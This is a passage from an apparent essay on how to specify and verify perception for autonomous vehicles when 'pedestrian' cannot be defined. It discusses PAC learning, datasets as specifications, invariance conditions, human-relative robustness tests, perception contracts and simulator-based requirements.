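| 2^20 | 0.000001 | 1 in 100 | 2,768 |
| 2^20 | 0.05 | 1 in a million | about 17 million |

Having a million times as many rules to choose from less than doubles the number of images needed, and extra confidence also requires few additional images. Lowering the error *ε* requires many more, because the number of images grows in proportion to 1/*ε*. For a car, the error rate matters most. A detector that processes ten images a second and gets 1 percent of them wrong makes a mistake every ten seconds on average. At one error in a million, it makes one about every 28 hours. As Aaronson points out, no finite number of images guarantees an error of zero, whereas a program that meets the specification for sorting is right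 on every list.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- *H* is finite, and someone fixed it before looking at the images.
- *H* contains the target, so one of the candidate rules is right about every image.
- All the labels are correct.
- The learner can find a rule that agrees with all of them.
- The images are independent of one another.
- The images that the detector meets in use come from the same distribution *D* as the training images.

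If *H* contained every possible function from images to answers, the bound would exceed the number of possible images, and the learner would gain nothing over a complete table. Real networks can represent fewer functions, but still far too many for this bound to be useful. At 32 bits each, VGGNet16's 138 million parameters allow up to about 2^4,400,000,000 different settings, and the bound for a 1 percent error is then about 300 billion images. Networks of this size do well on test images after training on far fewer. That doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives a sufficient number of images and not a necessary one, but it means that trust in these networks has to be justified some other way.

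The examples are often not independent either. Consecutive video frames from one drive show the same few pedestrians, so 100,000 frames may provide only as much information as a few thousand independent examples.

The assumption about the distribution matters most, because the theorem measures error only on *D*. If the training images contain almost no snow, a rule can stay within the tolerated error and still be wrong about every snowy image, so the guarantee doesn't protect a driver in northern Sweden. Even if the distribution stays the same, the guarantee doesn't cover the rare dangers that Salay and Czarnecki worry about. Valiant gives the example of an urn containing ten types of marble in unknown proportions. By his formula, about 2,900 draws give a 99 percent chance of seeing types that make up all but 1 percent of the urn, but the draws may still miss several types.

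### The theory as an answer to Hume

David Hume asked what justifies learning from the past. If someone has seen 500 ravens and all of them were black, why expect the next one to be black? Aaronson argues that PAC learning makes progress on this problem, because it describes a class of situations in which such reasoning provably works with high probability.

The bound also helps explain why people should prefer simple hypotheses. Writing down any rule in *H* takes about log₂|*H*| bits, so the rules in a small *H* all have short descriptions. If the descriptions are too long for the amount of data, some bad rules will fit all the labels by luck. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026), a survey of the theory, states that a short hypothesis that fits the observed labels is unlikely to generalise poorly. Examples can therefore come close to fixing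 a rule that nobody has stated, provided the rule is short enough relative to the number of examples. Nobody knows the length of the shortest rule for "pedestrian", and if it takes a million lines of code, the bound requires a very large dataset.

Aaronson discusses three drawbacks of the basic theorem. One is that its bound is useless when *H* is infinite, which is common because many hypotheses contain continuous quantities. Later work largely removed this drawback by replacing the number of rules with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number lies between *a* and *b*" can label two points in all four ways, but none can label three points in a row yes, no, yes. Their VC dimension is therefore 2, even though there are infinitely many of them. Learning from finitely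 many examples is possible for every distribution exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

The theorem also gives no method for finding a rule that fits. Under the standard conjectures of cryptography, some functions are quick to compute, but no efficient algorithm can learn them from examples. Goldberg and colleagues note that learning unrestricted circuits of reasonable size is intractable under these conjectures, though more restricted tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms. This doesn't seem to be much of a problem for image recognition, since training regularly finds networks that fit their labels.

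Aaronson considers the assumption that the distribution stays the same to be the most serious drawback of PAC learning. He writes that PAC learning models a student who crams for an exam by solving last year's problems, not a scientist who predicts a new kind of phenomenon. Hume questioned whether we can justify expecting the future to resemble the past, and the theorem assumes that it will. Everyone relies on some such assumption, including engineers who model anti-lock brakes. But new kinds of objects appear on streets more often than the laws of friction change, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a classifier trained on a dataset from before hoverboards will correctly classify people riding them.

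### Whether asking for a definition defeats itself

Another argument is that it makes no sense to require a definition before learning can begin. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, consider a network that must slow a car down when a stop sign appears. To state this requirement in terms of pixels, someone would have to capture the position, shape and orientation of every possible stop sign. If anyone could do that, they write, machine learning would be unnecessary, because a programmer could build a detector directly from the specification. Hu, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, likewise say that people use machine learning because they cannot specify clear requirements. Salay and Czarnecki therefore accept this premise, although they are critics of training sets.

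Suppose a regulator demands a complete definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels before approving a network. A company that could supply the definition could run it as a program and would not need the network, so the regulator would be allowing machine learning only where it has no use.

A definition doesn't provide a program for every task. The rules of Sudoku determine exactly which completed grids are correct but not how to find one, so someone with a full specification might still want a learned program to search for solutions. The gap is much smaller for yes-or-no recognition, because a computer that evaluates the definition on an image has thereby classified the image. But the evaluation might take an hour, and a car needs an answer in a fraction of a second. Engineers could then train a fast network to imitate the slow definition and check the network's answers against it, although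 no one has such a definition for pedestrians.

The argument therefore counts against demanding a complete definition in pixels, but it doesn't show that labels are an adequate replacement. If nobody can meet a safety requirement, the regulator can drop it, but can also refuse approval or approve the car only at walking pace. The argument also doesn't count against partial specifications, which someone can write without being able to program the whole detector. Xie and colleagues propose specifications that use a second network to recognise the stop sign, rather than relying on labels alone.

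### The comparison with people

Children learn the word "bird" from birds that people point out, and driving examiners do not ask candidates to define "pedestrian". If the lack of a definition disqualified a perception component, it would also disqualify every human driver. This seems a good reply to anyone who thinks that reliable recognition requires a definition. It does not settle whether a network trained on labels deserves the trust that people place in drivers, because that trust depends on much more than the examples a driver has seen.

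People do not start from nothing. Valiant notes that some human skills clearly seem to have a genetically preprogrammed element, though he counts recognising tables among the skills without any identifiable programming. In the theorem's terms, evolution may have narrowed *H* before a person sees the first example. By their first driving lesson, learners have also spent many years watching people move and disappear behind things, which teaches them more than 100,000 photographs labelled yes or no would.

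Because of this shared background, an examiner can learn a lot from a short test. Someone who notices pedestrians on a sunny morning will almost certainly notice them in light rain, so the examiner doesn't need to check both. Engineers cannot assume the same of a network. Hu and colleagues altered pictures of cars in eight ways, including blur, frost and a change of brightness. People easily recognise the cars, but ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, failed on three of the eight pictures. Critics chose these illustrations, and newer networks may well do better, but the pictures are enough to show that a network can match people on ordinary pictures and still fail on altered ones that people recognise easily. The researchers ran experiments with about 2,000 participants to find out how much alteration people tolerate.

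Drivers can also cope with not knowing what something is. A driver who sees a strange shape in the road slows down, and never has to decide whether a person on a hoverboard counts as a pedestrian, but the pedestrian function has to return yes or no. Engineers can make the car cautious when the score is close to the borderline, but the network can also give an unfamiliar object a confident wrong score. Every car that runs the network is then prone to the same mistake, while a driver's mistake affects only one car.

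Someone who trusts labels could answer that most of these differences need not exist. If a network handled blur, frost and strange objects as well as people do, an examiner could treat it more like a person. That seems right, but the evidence for doing so would come from comparing the network with people, not from the training set alone.

### The dataset as part of the specification

Delseny and colleagues take a more moderate position. After failing to define "pedestrian", they suggest that the training dataset can complement the written requirements, and that data may sometimes be the only way to specify what a function should do. Data can also introduce unintended behaviour. For both reasons, they conclude that engineers must treat the dataset as part of the system's specification and hold it to at least the same quality requirements as any other part, such as correctness, completeness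 and consistency.

Treating the dataset as a specification changes what counts as a defect. If two photographs show people in wheelchairs and only one is labelled "pedestrian", the labels contradict each other, and someone has to resolve the contradiction as they would one between two written requirements. If no photograph shows a wheelchair user, the specification has a gap, even if the network scores well. On the simpler view that examples are enough, both problems would only be imperfections in the training material.

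Completeness is the hardest of these to establish. Delseny and colleagues hold that it requires the dataset to be representative of the real environment, which engineers must again check without a full description of that environment. They think datasets for some uses come closer to this than others. In one breast cancer project, nearly 90,000 mammograms all showed the same part of the body and came from a carefully calibrated process, so the remaining variation was largely due to known factors such as age and body size. An engineer can check whether the sample covers those factors. They consider a similar approach futile for recognising objects in video unless the engineers severely restrict the conditions in which the system may operate. They also report that their group disagreed over whether only the test data should have to be representative. That would be easier, but a team might then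 discover late in development that its training data were poor.

By their own standard, then, nobody can show that the street-image part of the specification is complete. They grant that completeness is usually hard to show for written specifications too, but think machine learning makes it even harder.

Barzamini and Rahimi (2022), in *CADE*, agree that requirements for perception are moving from written rules into training data, but they raise a more basic objection. Lists of quality criteria usually lack a reference point. For example, a requirement that pedestrian data be complete doesn't specify how much data is enough or what to compare it with. A larger dataset can't serve as the reference, because its collection was just as arbitrary. Their tool therefore takes the name of a concept, gathers written knowledge about it and extracts the features that vary between its instances. It also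 extracts features from the dataset, and reports any that appear in the texts but not in the dataset. In three common driving datasets it found several under-represented variants, and on average about 75 percent of the topics it generated were relevant.

This gives engineers a standard to check a dataset against, but that standard is a description in words. Judging whether a dataset is correct and complete requires a standard outside it, so the moderate position seems to need at least a partial written account of the concept. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that specifying training data is still an open challenge, and that assumptions about where a system will operate often remain implicit in the choice of dataset.

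### Example sets as executable specifications

Many software developers treat examples as specifications. Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, gave an influential account of this in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. In ordinary programming, people write source code and a compiler turns it into a program. In Karpathy's analogy, the source code consists mostly of the dataset, which "defines the desirable behavior", and the rough design of the network, and training compiles them into the finished network. Romao, Araújo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* that such a system can therefore behave incorrectly even when its code is technically correct.

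Karpathy later said, in a remark O'Reilly quotes, that the old kind of software easily automates what people can specify and the new kind what they can verify. This may be the best practical argument for labels, since a person who cannot define "pedestrian" can still look at a photograph and say whether the software's answer is right. But some tasks are easier to verify than others. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) ranks tasks by the quality of feedback a learner gets. Tasks like compiling code, where a machine can check every output at once, are at the top. Image classification is two levels lower, among tasks with noisy feedback, where success depends on the data.

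Recent work applies the idea to testing more than to training. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, defines an "evaluation-led specification" as a curated set of examples, often called a golden set, together with some quality measures and a threshold for each. Write *G* for the golden set, *q*ⱼ for the measures and *τ*ⱼ for the thresholds. A version *c* of the system is acceptable if

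*q*ⱼ(*c*, *G*) ≤ *τ*ⱼ for every *j*.

For a pedestrian detector, *G* might contain 10,000 labelled photographs. The thresholds might allow the detector to miss 1 percent of pedestrians, raise a false alarm on 2 percent of empty roads and take 50 milliseconds per image. A computer can run this check on every new version, which is why Alenezi calls the specification executable.

The condition is exact, but it covers only the images in *G*. A program that stored those 10,000 photographs with their labels and answered no to everything else would pass. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying business software built on AI agents, reserves part of the golden set for the final check before release and restricts access to it, so that nobody can tune the system to those cases. The memorising program would fail on hidden examples, but passing them is evidence about other images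 only if the hidden examples resemble those images. Alenezi adds that a system can stop being acceptable without anyone changing it, because the world has changed, so the examples and thresholds have to change too.

Much of the practical advice comes from business software, where mistakes usually do less harm than they do on a road. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) compares evaluations to product requirement documents and uses the example of turning customers' emails into scheduled sales demonstrations. Experts map dozens of sample emails to the outputs they want, and the set becomes an "authoritative reference" for their judgement. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. That is sensible for a sales assistant, which can fail a few times while its makers collect examples, but the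 makers of a braking system need most of their examples before the failures happen.

These methods also depend on written rules more than the word "golden" suggests. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* requires each task to be clear enough that two independent experts would reach the same verdict. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, at least two experts label a sample separately before anyone relies on the set. If they keep disagreeing, the developers usually take it as a sign that a written rule is ambiguous and review it.

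## The view that something other than the concept should be specified

Some engineers accept that nobody will define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, but they want to check a detector against more than labels. They look for a related requirement that people can state exactly. This requirement may cover only some of the detector's answers, compare the detector with people, or describe how the whole car must behave without mentioning pedestrians.

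### Conditions that every correct answer must meet

Salay and Czarnecki ask developers to write the strongest partial specification they can, the one that leaves the least to machine learning. One of their examples is the necessary condition that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall. They claim only that this condition holds with high likelihood, and a few people have been taller. It is still more useful to a programmer than *Ped1*, their condition about heads, arms and legs, because sensors can measure height.

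A single photograph isn't enough to measure an object's height. Its height in the image depends on its true height divided by its distance, so a 4-foot child 10 metres away fills as many rows of pixels as an 8-foot post 20 metres away. The car needs another sensor to measure distance, such as radar or lidar, which times reflected laser pulses. It also has to work out where one object ends and the next begins. If the software merges a man and the bus shelter behind him into one object 9 feet tall, the rule excludes him.

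Other partial specifications state which changes to an image should leave the answer alone. Let *g* be a function that alters images. Salay and Czarnecki call *g* an invariant of the classifier *F* if

*F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*) for every image *I*.

Their example is *moveRight*, which shifts an image's content one pixel to the right. They also suggest invariance to snow, lighting, season and clutter. A tester can check such a condition on any photograph, even an unlabelled one, by comparing the network's outputs before and after the change.

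The *moveRight* condition is false if taken literally. Suppose black pixels fill the gap that each shift leaves. After 224 shifts, an image 224 pixels wide is entirely black. If no shift may change the answer, every image must get the same answer as the black image. Developers therefore have to restrict the condition to shifts that keep the pedestrian in view, which requires knowing where the pedestrian is. Snow needs a similar restriction, because enough snow would hide any pedestrian.

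With suitable restrictions, these conditions are useful throughout development. Developers can take a labelled photograph, use a generative network to add snow to it, and keep the label. They can choose a convolutional network, which is designed to respond in much the same way to an image and a shifted copy of it. During training, they can add a penalty to the loss function whenever the network violates a condition.

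One way to calculate such a penalty is to turn logic into arithmetic. Take the rule that nothing is both a car and a pedestrian. In Gödel's version of fuzzy logic, the truth of "A and B" is the smaller of the two scores, so an object that scores 0.9 as a car and 0.6 as a pedestrian breaks the rule to degree 0.6. Training then lowers that number, which requires no label for the object. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of work on automated driving, reports that constraints of this kind improved a standard measure of detection by up to 3.95 percent when only a fifth of the data had labels. The gain is modest, and the network still learned what cars and pedestrians look like from the labelled fifth.

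A monitor can also check the conditions while the car is driving and put the car into a safe state if one fails. For example, if the network detects a pedestrian but the lidar measures the object as 11 feet tall, one of them is wrong. But a necessary condition such as a height limit can expose only false alarms, because it applies only when the network detects a pedestrian. Comparing the network's outputs for an image and a shifted copy can expose some misses, but not when the network misses the person in both.

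A more basic limitation is that a useless detector can satisfy all of these conditions. A detector that returns no for every image never reports a pedestrian taller than 8 feet, and its answer stays the same when the image is shifted or snow is added. To exclude it, developers need a sufficient condition, which requires a yes for certain images. Salay and Czarnecki's example of one is *Ped1*, which depends on undefined words like "leg". In practice, the labels determine which images require a yes.

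Describing the concept in more detail does not remove the dependence on labels. In *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept, Pedestrian*, Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (2021) tried to partially specify "pedestrian" through the words people use with it. They searched Google's collection of digitised books for nouns and verbs within four words of "pedestrian", and added related words from online dictionaries and similar sources. This gave 3,273 words, 1,207 of them distinct. They scored each word's similarity to "pedestrian" using language models built from Wikipedia and Google News, kept roughly the top quarter, and organised the results into a semantic web, a network of topics and relations.

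The web contained "wheelchair", which most of the common pedestrian datasets lacked. The researchers collected pictures of people in wheelchairs, added them to a training set and retrained a detector, which then detected pedestrians more accurately. The method found this important gap because people had written about wheelchair users. It could hardly have found hoverboard riders, because it searched only books printed before 2000. The most frequent neighbours of "pedestrian" also include "mall", "bridge" and "zone", so someone has to decide which words describe pedestrians. "Wheelchair" has no definition in pixels either, so the researchers had to collect photographs.

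### Falling back on height when the detector is unsure

Salay and Czarnecki also use the height condition as a backup classifier. They adapt the Simplex architecture, a control engineering design that pairs a complex, error-prone module with a simple, verified one. Knowing that an object is a pedestrian helps a driving system because people can change direction at any moment, while a rolling barrel just obeys physical laws. The car should therefore plan more cautiously near a pedestrian.

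Suppose the developers trust the network whenever it is at least 90 percent confident. If it classifies an object as a pedestrian with 97 percent confidence, the car plans for a pedestrian. If its confidence is only 55 percent, the car uses the height rule instead. The rule classifies a 5-foot object as a pedestrian, and the car slows down. If the object is 12 feet tall, the rule excludes a pedestrian, and the car treats the object as something else, perhaps a lorry.

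The rule is deliberately crude. Most cars, dogs and post boxes are also under 8 feet tall, and Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that treating them all as pedestrians all the time would be unrealistic. Applying the rule only to doubtful objects means that fewer things are wrongly treated as pedestrians. This is also more efficient than treating every doubtful object as a pedestrian, because the rule still excludes the tall ones.

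The fallback helps only if the network's confidence is low when its answer is wrong. If it classifies a man in a bulky costume as a bush with 98 percent confidence, the car never applies the height rule, even though he is well under 8 feet tall. Developers often measure confidence by how far an input lies from the boundary at which the network's answer would change. Salay and Czarnecki note that this measure becomes less reliable for rarer inputs, which is a problem because unusual pedestrians are a large part of the reason for having a fallback. They suggest Bayesian methods, which represent uncertainty about the network itself, as a better source of confidence scores. Developers would still have to test those scores on examples.

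### People's performance as the standard

Another approach uses people as the reference without asking them to define the concept. Hu and colleagues, including Salay and Czarnecki, propose that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the machine's. This requirement covers much larger changes than proofs of local robustness usually do. Those proofs limit how far each pixel value may move, which is a poor guide to what people notice. For example, slightly brightening a whole photograph changes every pixel, but hardly anyone would mind.

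To measure how much an image has changed for a human viewer, the researchers combine two existing measures of image quality. One, VSNR, is infinite when people cannot see the change. The other, VIF, estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. It is 1 for a perfect copy, lower for a degraded one, and above 1 if the change improves the image. For an original *x* and an altered version *x′*, the visual change is

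Δᵥ(*x*, *x′*) = 0 if VSNR is infinite or VIF is above 1, and 1 − VIF(*x*, *x′*) otherwise.

A score near 0 means the picture looks as good as before, and a score near 1 means little of the original information is left. In the paper's illustrations, a brightened image of a car scores 0.507 and a badly blurred one scores 0.985.

Hu and colleagues chose the alterations using a checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision, from poor light to an unfocused camera. Of 50 alterations in two software libraries, 45 matched a hazard on the list. They selected eight of those that could vary continuously: frost, defocus blur, brightness, contrast, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise and two kinds of colour change.

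About 2,000 people recruited online then looked at photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Each photograph appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern of noise, and the participant answered "car" or "not car". Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The researchers collected 40,000 answers for altered pictures and 40,000 for originals. They repeated the experiment with four of the alterations on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are much smaller.

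They sorted the pictures by Δᵥ and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse. This gave two thresholds for each alteration. Up to the first, people were as accurate as they were on the originals. Up to the second, people gave the same answer as for the original about as often as they did after a barely visible change. The table shows the thresholds for three alterations.

| Alteration | Accuracy holds up to (ImageNet) | Answers stay the same up to (ImageNet) | Accuracy holds up to (CIFAR-10) | Answers stay the same up to (CIFAR-10) |
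|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The thresholds become requirements for the network. For frost on ImageNet, the network's accuracy must not fall as long as the visual change is at most 0.84, and its answers must not change more often than they do after minimal frost as long as the visual change is at most 0.91. A computer can test both requirements by generating frosted pictures within these ranges. An existing benchmark of altered ImageNet pictures did not cover the full range of frost, blur and noise that people tolerate, so it would have missed some failures.

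None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 percent confidence, but the shortfalls on ImageNet were small. ResNet50 correctly classified 99.57 percent of the original pictures as car or not car, and 99.07 percent of the frosted ones. Some models slightly exceeded the target for unchanged answers, but not by enough to pass with that confidence. The drops were larger on CIFAR-10, where one network's accuracy fell from 99.48 to 94.14 percent under frost.

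The statistical test was also very strict. For Gaussian noise, ResNet50's estimated loss of accuracy was 0.0045, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. A model passed only if its estimated loss plus 1.645 standard deviations was zero or less, and ResNet50's total was 0.0145. With the same standard deviation, even a network that lost no accuracy would have failed. It would have needed to score about one percentage point higher on noisy pictures than on clean ones, and ResNet50 already got 99.53 percent of the clean ones right. The failure of all 13 models is therefore weak evidence of a large gap between networks and people.

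Later work by the same group, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), provides better evidence. It compared networks with people across 14 alterations, ranging from the untouched picture to complete distortion. The gap in robustness was larger than previously known, even though networks had overtaken people in accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Some alterations affect people in similar ways, so future experiments may not have to test each one separately.

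Human performance is a reasonable minimum standard, but it builds human error into the requirement. If people stop recognising cars beyond a certain amount of frost, the requirement allows the network to fail there too, even if it could have done better. People who have only a fifth of a second to look may fail at a lower level of frost than a driver who watches the road continuously. The threshold also depends on the size of the experiment, since a larger one can detect a smaller loss of accuracy.

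The requirement does not remove the need for labels either. To measure accuracy, testers need to know which pictures show cars. They can check whether the answers stay the same without labels, which helps when the images are unlabelled. But a network that always answers "not a car" never changes its answer, and its accuracy is equally poor with and without frost. It would satisfy both requirements, apart from the margin that the statistical test adds. The comparison with people tests whether a competent classifier stays reliable in bad weather, but developers need labels to show that it is competent in the first place.

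A car maker would also have to repeat the experiment. The frost threshold is 0.84 for ImageNet but 0.61 for CIFAR-10, so neither number necessarily applies to pedestrians filmed by a car's camera. Hu and colleagues think that results from one set of road scenes would apply to others taken in the same area with similar cameras. They point out that the experiment takes much less time than labelling. People spent about 1,000 seconds looking at the pictures for each alteration, compared with perhaps 600,000 seconds to label a training set of 100,000 images three times.

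### Specifying the whole car

Seshia and colleagues would rather not specify the detector at all. If a problem is too hard, they write, perhaps people should change the problem. They propose specifying the behaviour of the entire system, or of a part large enough to specify precisely. For an autonomous car, they suggest keeping a minimum distance from any object while moving. Write *v*(*t*) for the car's speed at time *t* and *d*(*t*) for its distance from the nearest object. The requirement is then

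for every *t*, if *v*(*t*) > 0 then *d*(*t*) ≥ *d*_min.

As Seshia and colleagues point out, the formula "says nothing about any component that uses machine learning". It refers to speed and distance, which are physical quantities, so it avoids the dispute over wheelchairs and skateboards.

In a simulator, engineers can check this requirement directly, because the simulator tracks where everything is. They connect the perception software and the controller to a model of the car, then search simulated drives for scenes in which the car gets too close to something. In lecture slides on this method, Seshia gives the goal as braking when an obstacle is near. The object detectors in the system were trained on ImageNet and on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes. The labels are therefore still used to train the detector, but are no longer used to judge whether the car passes the test.

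A requirement on the whole car also helps identify which perception errors matter. Missing a pedestrian 300 metres away for a tenth of a second does no harm, while missing one 15 metres away can be fatal, but simply counting errors weights the two equally. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) uses this idea to design the perception component. In one example, a network estimates a pendulum's angle from noisy images, and a controller tries to keep the pendulum within 45 degrees of upright. The controller always succeeds with perfect perception, but errors are inevitable, so the aim is to train a network that avoids those most likely to make the pendulum fall.

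Engineers can also use a system-level requirement to build a safety envelope, a set of limits within which learned software may operate freely. In Salay and Czarnecki's version, a conventional program that detects objects of any kind runs alongside a learned pedestrian classifier. Only the conventional program is responsible for preventing collisions, while the classifier can make the driving smoother or more efficient. Seshia and colleagues describe a similar technique for control, in which engineers calculate the envelope in advance and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller within it. If the envelope is right, mistakes by the learned part can make the ride unpleasant but cannot cause a crash.

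### Bounds on the error of perception

To prove that a car keeps its distance, engineers still have to assume something about perception. They can state that assumption as a bound on the difference between the true state of the world and the state the perception software reports. A perception contract is such a bound that is tight enough to prove the car safe.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h, and can brake at 7.5 metres per second squared. It needs 15²/(2 × 7.5) = 15 metres to stop, and it must stay at least 2 metres from the obstacle. The perception software estimates the distance ten times a second, and the contract allows each estimate to be wrong by up to 1 metre. The car travels 1.5 metres between estimates. If it brakes as soon as an estimate is 19.5 metres or less, it stops more than 2 metres away, assuming the brakes respond at once.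 The previous estimate was above 19.5 metres, so the true distance was then above 18.5 metres. The distance is still above 17 metres when the car starts braking, and above 2 metres when it stops.

The argument works for a pedestrian, a wheelchair user or a fridge. It shows how accurate the perception software must be without defining what it perceives. Engineers can compensate for a change in one number by changing another, for example by accepting an error of 3 metres and braking 2 metres earlier.

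*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a study of automated aircraft landing, gives the general form. A contract allows a set of estimates for each state of the aircraft. Engineers must show that the real perception software produces only estimates the contract allows, and that the aircraft meets its requirement whichever allowed estimates it receives. It follows that the real aircraft meets the requirement.

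*M* has to cover every state that the aircraft can reach, and finding those states seems to require knowing how perception behaves. The method avoids this apparent circularity by starting with a very rough set that certainly includes all of those states. A contract for this large set can still be enough to prove a much stronger requirement.

The weak point is showing that the real software satisfies the contract. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), researchers have built contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and have used them to prove, for example, that a car does not leave its lane. The data pair images with true positions, so they amount to another labelled dataset. These labels are better than most because an instrument can measure a position, so annotators need not agree on what a word means. But the data are finite, so a contract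 that held for 100,000 images may fail on the next one, and the proof then no longer applies.

*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) works backwards from what the software reports to the true values that are possible given that report. It allows contracts that are only approximately correct, because the relation between the true value and the report is partly random and a bound that never fails is unrealistic to require. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic, like the one in PAC learning.

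A new environment can also invalidate a contract. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) try to measure the extent of this problem. They divide the possible states of a system into small cells and record how often perception errors of each size occur in each cell, with a margin of uncertainty around each frequency. A program then calculates *β*, the highest probability of failure that any frequencies within those margins allow. Next, they use data from the new environment to estimate 1 − *γ*, the probability that its error frequencies also lie within the margins. They can then say, with confidence 1 − *γ*, that the system behaves safely with probability at least 1 − *β*. If *γ* is 0.1 and *β* is 0.02, engineers can be 90 percent confident that at least 98 percent of runs are safe.

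This seems much better than assuming that nothing has changed. But the engineers have to collect data in the new environment before they can rely on the result, which does not help a driver who meets the first snow of the year. Peper and colleagues also prefer to summarise the cells' confidence by its median, so that a few cells with little data don't dominate. Up to half of the cells may then have lower confidence than the median, and rare, dangerous states are likely to have little data. They tested the method on an artificial navigation task and on a simulated car that rocks back and forth to climb a hill, both far simpler than driving on a street.

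Contracts work best when perception estimates a quantity. In the braking example, the software always reports some distance to the obstacle, and only the size of the error varies. But if the software misses the obstacle, it reports no distance or the distance to something further away, and the error can be as large as the length of the road. A contract that rules this out has to require the software to detect every obstacle.

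### Whether "object" is easier than "pedestrian"

The minimum-distance requirement refers to "any object", and the car has to perceive objects too. Salay and Czarnecki have a point in leaving obstacle detection to conventional programming, because engineers can state a rule about lidar reflections without mentioning legs or heads. The lidar only has to detect whether something 12 metres ahead reflects light.

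"Object" also needs a definition, because not everything that reflects light is an obstacle. A plastic bag, a cloud of exhaust and a wet leaf can all reflect light. If the car has to keep its distance from all of them, it will brake hard for a bag on a motorway, and the driver behind may hit it. If engineers program the software to ignore bags, they need a way to recognise bags, and someone has to make sure that the software never mistakes a child in a pale raincoat for one. They could use size and density instead of names, but then they would have to decide how small and how light an obstacle may be. "Object" is still probably easier to define than "pedestrian", because if engineers choose cautiously, a wrong decision about its boundary usually leads to unnecessary braking.

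The problem is worse when objects can move. A car can avoid a lamp post by steering around it, but a person on the pavement may step into the road. A car that couldn't tell them apart would have to assume that either could move. Suppose a lamp post stands 2 metres from the car's path and the car must allow for it to approach at 3 metres per second, a slow run. The lamp post could then reach the path in 0.67 seconds. If the car brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared, it can be sure of stopping in that time only if it reacts instantly and is travelling at no more than 18 km/h. On a street lined with lamp posts, it would have to drive this slowly the whole way.

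Seshia and colleagues recognise this difficulty when they discuss modelling traffic. If the model allows other road users to do almost anything, verification produces so many unrealistic failures that it becomes useless. To rule out unrealistic behaviour, engineers have to specify what each kind of road user is likely to do, and the car has to identify which kind it is facing. If the classification is wrong or keeps changing, the car can mispredict what the road user will do, as happened before an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle in 2018.

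Salay and Czarnecki accept that the broader requirement is not always enough. Detecting all obstacles includes detecting all pedestrians, so the requirement is sufficient for avoiding collisions. But if the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it has to identify which one is a person.

Traffic law also depends on classes. Manas and colleagues describe how researchers have translated parts of German traffic law and the Vienna Convention into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. A planner can directly enforce a safe following distance written as *d* ≥ *d*_min. Other rules need more than distances. For example, a car may have to stop for a school bus with flashing lights even if there is plenty of room to pass.

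Peper and colleagues give an example that shows what can happen when a class enters the formula. The requirement is that a car must make an emergency stop within five seconds whenever it observes a pedestrian in the road. In temporal logic, this becomes

G(*pedestrian* ⇒ F[0,5] *speed* = 0),

where G means "at all times" and F[0,5] means "at some point in the next five seconds". The formula is exact, but someone has to decide when *pedestrian* is true. If the car's own detector decides, a car that never detects anyone satisfies the formula perfectly. If an outside observer decides, the observer has to apply the concept that nobody could define.

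The distance requirement avoids this problem, because engineers can measure distances independently of the car's detector. It is a good test of whether a car has kept clear of things, and it detects any failure of perception that ends in a near miss. But the car can't use the requirement to identify what is in front of it during the drive.

### A simulator as the definition

The remaining proposal does define the concept, but in a simulator. A program that draws street scenes takes a list of scene parameters, such as the number of pedestrians, their positions, the shape of the road and the weather, and produces an image. Programmers have written many programs of this kind, although nobody can write a rule that identifies pedestrians from pixels.

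In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin and colleagues use this to state what perception has to achieve. Let *s* be a list of scene parameters, *g* the simulator and *p* the perception component. The simulator turns *s* into the image *g*(*s*), and the perception component should recover the parameters from that image:

for every *s*, *p*(*g*(*s*)) = *s*.

Exact recovery is usually unnecessary. Engineers can require only that ‖*s* − *p*(*g*(*s*))‖ ≤ *ε* for some tolerance *ε*, or ask only for the parameters that matter for driving, such as where the pedestrians are. The requirement applies to every image the simulator could produce, so a proof would also cover the scenes that nobody has run in ordinary testing. The requirement also rules out a detector that always answers no, because the parameters include whether a pedestrian is present.

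This comes closer to a real specification of perception than the other substitutes. It also separates perception from driving rules, so engineers could prove the perception component correct once and then check different planning software for countries with different traffic laws.

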